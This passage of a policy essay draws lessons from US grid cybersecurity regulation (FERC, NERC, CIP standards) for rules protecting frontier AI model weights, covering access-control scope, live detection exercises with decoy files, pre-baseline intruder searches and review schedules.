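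With that power, FERC could have added the missing access-control systems itself in 2025. The power would not have shortened the 11 years before FERC proposed anything, because the obstacle then was that nobody used the powers that already existed. Thomas' committee might have helped more in that period if its members had been willing to recommend a costly new duty for their own employers.

The question is now practical. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, for a frontier AI standards body. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US brokers under federal supervision.

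Mitch and colleagues are more cautious about industry leadership. They cite a 2019 government review that found the CIP standards did not fully cover a leading set of cybersecurity practices. They note that no AI industry group has enforcement powers like those Congress gave NERC. One option they present is a mandatory federal regime with inspections, penalties and government break-in tests.

NERC may soon regulate AI data centers for a different reason. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for "computational loads", whose size and sensitivity to changes in voltage and frequency can disturb the grid. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) gives NERC's deadline as the end of 2026.

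IFP urged FERC to include cybersecurity standards for large data centers, because an attacker who controlled one could switch its power use on and off to destabilize the grid. It expected no enforceable requirements before 2028 and wanted interim security conditions for data centers that seek faster grid connections. Such rules would protect power and cooling systems, but a data center could comply with them and still have weak protection for the model weights stored there.

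### Covering access systems from the start

The grid's experience suggests four lessons for rules on protecting model weights. The first is to cover the systems that control access as well as the machines that store the weights. CIP-015-1 omitted access-control systems outside the perimeter, which delayed their monitoring by a year.

At an AI company, these systems include login servers and the tools that approve access to weights. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends the highest level of protection for the management network, which controls servers and their built-in software, because an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends protecting stored checkpoints too, since each is a portable copy of a partly trained model.

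Almost every computer at a modern company uses the login system, so a broad rule could cover the whole company and leave its security staff with too much to protect. FERC avoided this on the grid by excluding ordinary office equipment, but this also excluded some useful evidence. A weight-protection rule could instead cover any system that can grant access to the weights or change who has access. The list of such systems would still be long at some companies, but an auditor could check it.

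### Testing detection with live exercises

Documents can show that a company has a detection system, but a live exercise like CISA's can test whether anyone responds. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government teams, which already test some defense contractors for free, could do the same for AI developers. They also propose requiring quarterly reports on how quickly companies detect and respond to incidents. For weights, a tester could place a harmless file of the same size beside the real ones, try to copy it out slowly, and measure how long staff take to intervene and how much data leaves before they do. The regulator could compare that response time with the limit on outbound data. None of these authors proposes this test, but it would measure incident response and the outbound limit together.

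The best argument against live exercises is that they create a security risk. Testers would learn how to reach some of the world's most valuable files, and a foreign intelligence service might target them or their reports. A regulator could reduce this risk by using decoy files and a small, vetted team. Companies might also prepare for the expected test and neglect other attacks, a problem the regulator could reduce by changing the exercise each time. The regulator would still need documents, because no exercise can cover every method of attack.

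### Searching before setting a baseline

CIP-015-1 does not require a utility to search for existing intruders before it sets a baseline, so the baseline could include their activity. A weight-protection rule could require such a search, or at least an explanation of every account and connection that can reach the weights.

However, a search cannot prove that no intruder is present, because a skilled one may stay inactive until it ends. A clean result could make staff too confident, and the search could delay monitoring that would have caught another intruder. These are good reasons to start monitoring at once and treat the first baseline as provisional, but not to skip the search.

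AI developers have an advantage here because they often build new data centers. Redwood suggests allowing free movement in and out of a new facility before training begins and restricting it afterward. A developer could also check the equipment and set a baseline before any valuable weights arrive. These steps would not remove an intruder who came with the hardware or already controlled an engineer's account.

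### Fixing review dates

Fixed review dates would require someone to check regularly whether a rule still fits the threat. With such reviews, grid regulators might have considered monitoring internal traffic years earlier. They might also have decided again to wait, since the reasons for delay would still have applied.

Reviews also give opponents a regular chance to weaken a rule. New York removed the RAISE Act's requirement for reasonable security protections before the Act took effect. An expiry date would be riskier still. Mitch and colleagues note that the legal authority for the chemical-site rules lapsed in 2023, leaving the government unable to enforce them. A weight-protection rule should therefore stay in force during reviews.

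It is harder to decide how often to hold reviews. Thiergart and colleagues focus on buildings, chips and other measures that companies must plan years in advance, and frequent changes could waste those investments. But AI models went from partial to complete success on the cooling-tower test in about two months. A rule could require a review of its long-term construction standards every few years and of its assumptions about attackers at least once a year, with an extra review after a major theft or a sudden gain in AI hacking ability.
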